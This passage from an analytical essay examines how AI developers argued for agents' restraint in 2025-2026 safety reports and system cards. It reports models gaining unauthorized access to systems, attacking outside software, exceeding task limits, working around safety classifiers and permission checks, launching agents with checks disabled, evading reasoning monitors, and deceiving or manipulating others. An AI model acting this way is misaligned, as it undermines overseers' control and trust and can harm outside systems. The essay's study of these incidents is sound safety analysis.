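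The agent may also have misunderstood its situation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents, first reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks a real system while believing it is simulated may not attack one it knows is real. This explanation is harder to apply to a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

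Testers can check whether an agent misread an instruction by making the instruction clearer and repeating the test. The institute did this with GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges, according to OpenAI's system card. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most of these actions, but not all. In a subset of runs likely to produce such behavior, Astra considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning every time but still often went beyond them.

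The cause of an extreme choice may not matter much for deciding whether to deploy an agent, since buying up a supplier by mistake has the same effect as doing it on purpose. The cause matters more for deciding what to fix. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misread its task, but they will not help if the agent understood the limit and ignored it.

### What developers claimed in 2025 and 2026

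Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would, on their own initiative, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk very low but not fully negligible, and appeared alongside a review by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026.

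Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) combines several kinds of evidence about sabotage. One claim draws on an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Another concerns what to expect of a model before testing it, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce subtly misaligned models even for study. This background evidence is valuable because it does not depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, but it assumes that each new model resembles its predecessors in the ways that matter for sabotage.

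In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behavior in security evaluations. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The company therefore gave a few incidents more weight than an argument it had not given up, which seems reasonable because the incidents gave it cause to doubt the argument's assumptions.

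OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra's restraint is mostly behavioral. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests in OpenAI's system card. The first three were run at maximum reasoning effort, and the last without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's decision | 5% | 0% |
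| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a system planted outside its assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the tests involving the reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned to pass them. This makes them better evidence about new situations than tests that resemble the training tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of failures does not establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings. This is correct, and the zeros in the table support a claim only about the tests.

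The office tests are the closest to purchasing. They were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, though every task had a safe solution. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions was 6.8%, compared with 38.0% for Sol. With the default approval policy, the rates were 4.3% and 7.4%. A company could use these figures to argue that Astra is more restrained than Sol, but not that Astra can safely make purchases without supervision.

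OpenAI also used behavioral evidence to decide against releasing a model. In late September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, the company confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions. The model had been due in October and was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

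OpenAI could make this decision without knowing whether GPT-6.1 Astra was a maximizer, because the tests had shown behavior that it was unwilling to accept in a released model, whatever the cause. The decision also illustrates the risk of relying on experience with earlier models, since GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor in most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Developers use internal evidence mostly to check how far they can trust their behavioral results. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI also read their models' written reasoning, but this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could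 make it write much less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

Developers also examine this evidence for something other than mildness. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with such checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic notes that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. That is reassuring if the worry is a hidden goal, but designers of mild agents are trying to avoid agents that break through restrictions to finish their assigned tasks. OpenAI similarly attributes most misaligned behavior in coding to overeagerness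 and to reading instructions too permissively.

OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, which is the closest either company comes to claiming that a model has limited ambition. This claim is about behavior, and it does not imply that Astra stops once a result is good enough, because an agent can stay within its scope and still use every permitted means to raise its score.

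A claim of limited ambition also has to state which instructions it covers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective" in some test environments. The model then appeared more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers. A purchasing agent might similarly stop at a 95% chance of success under its usual instructions but search much further if a manager asks for the best possible deal. If the company tested only the usual instructions, its safety case should not cover that request.
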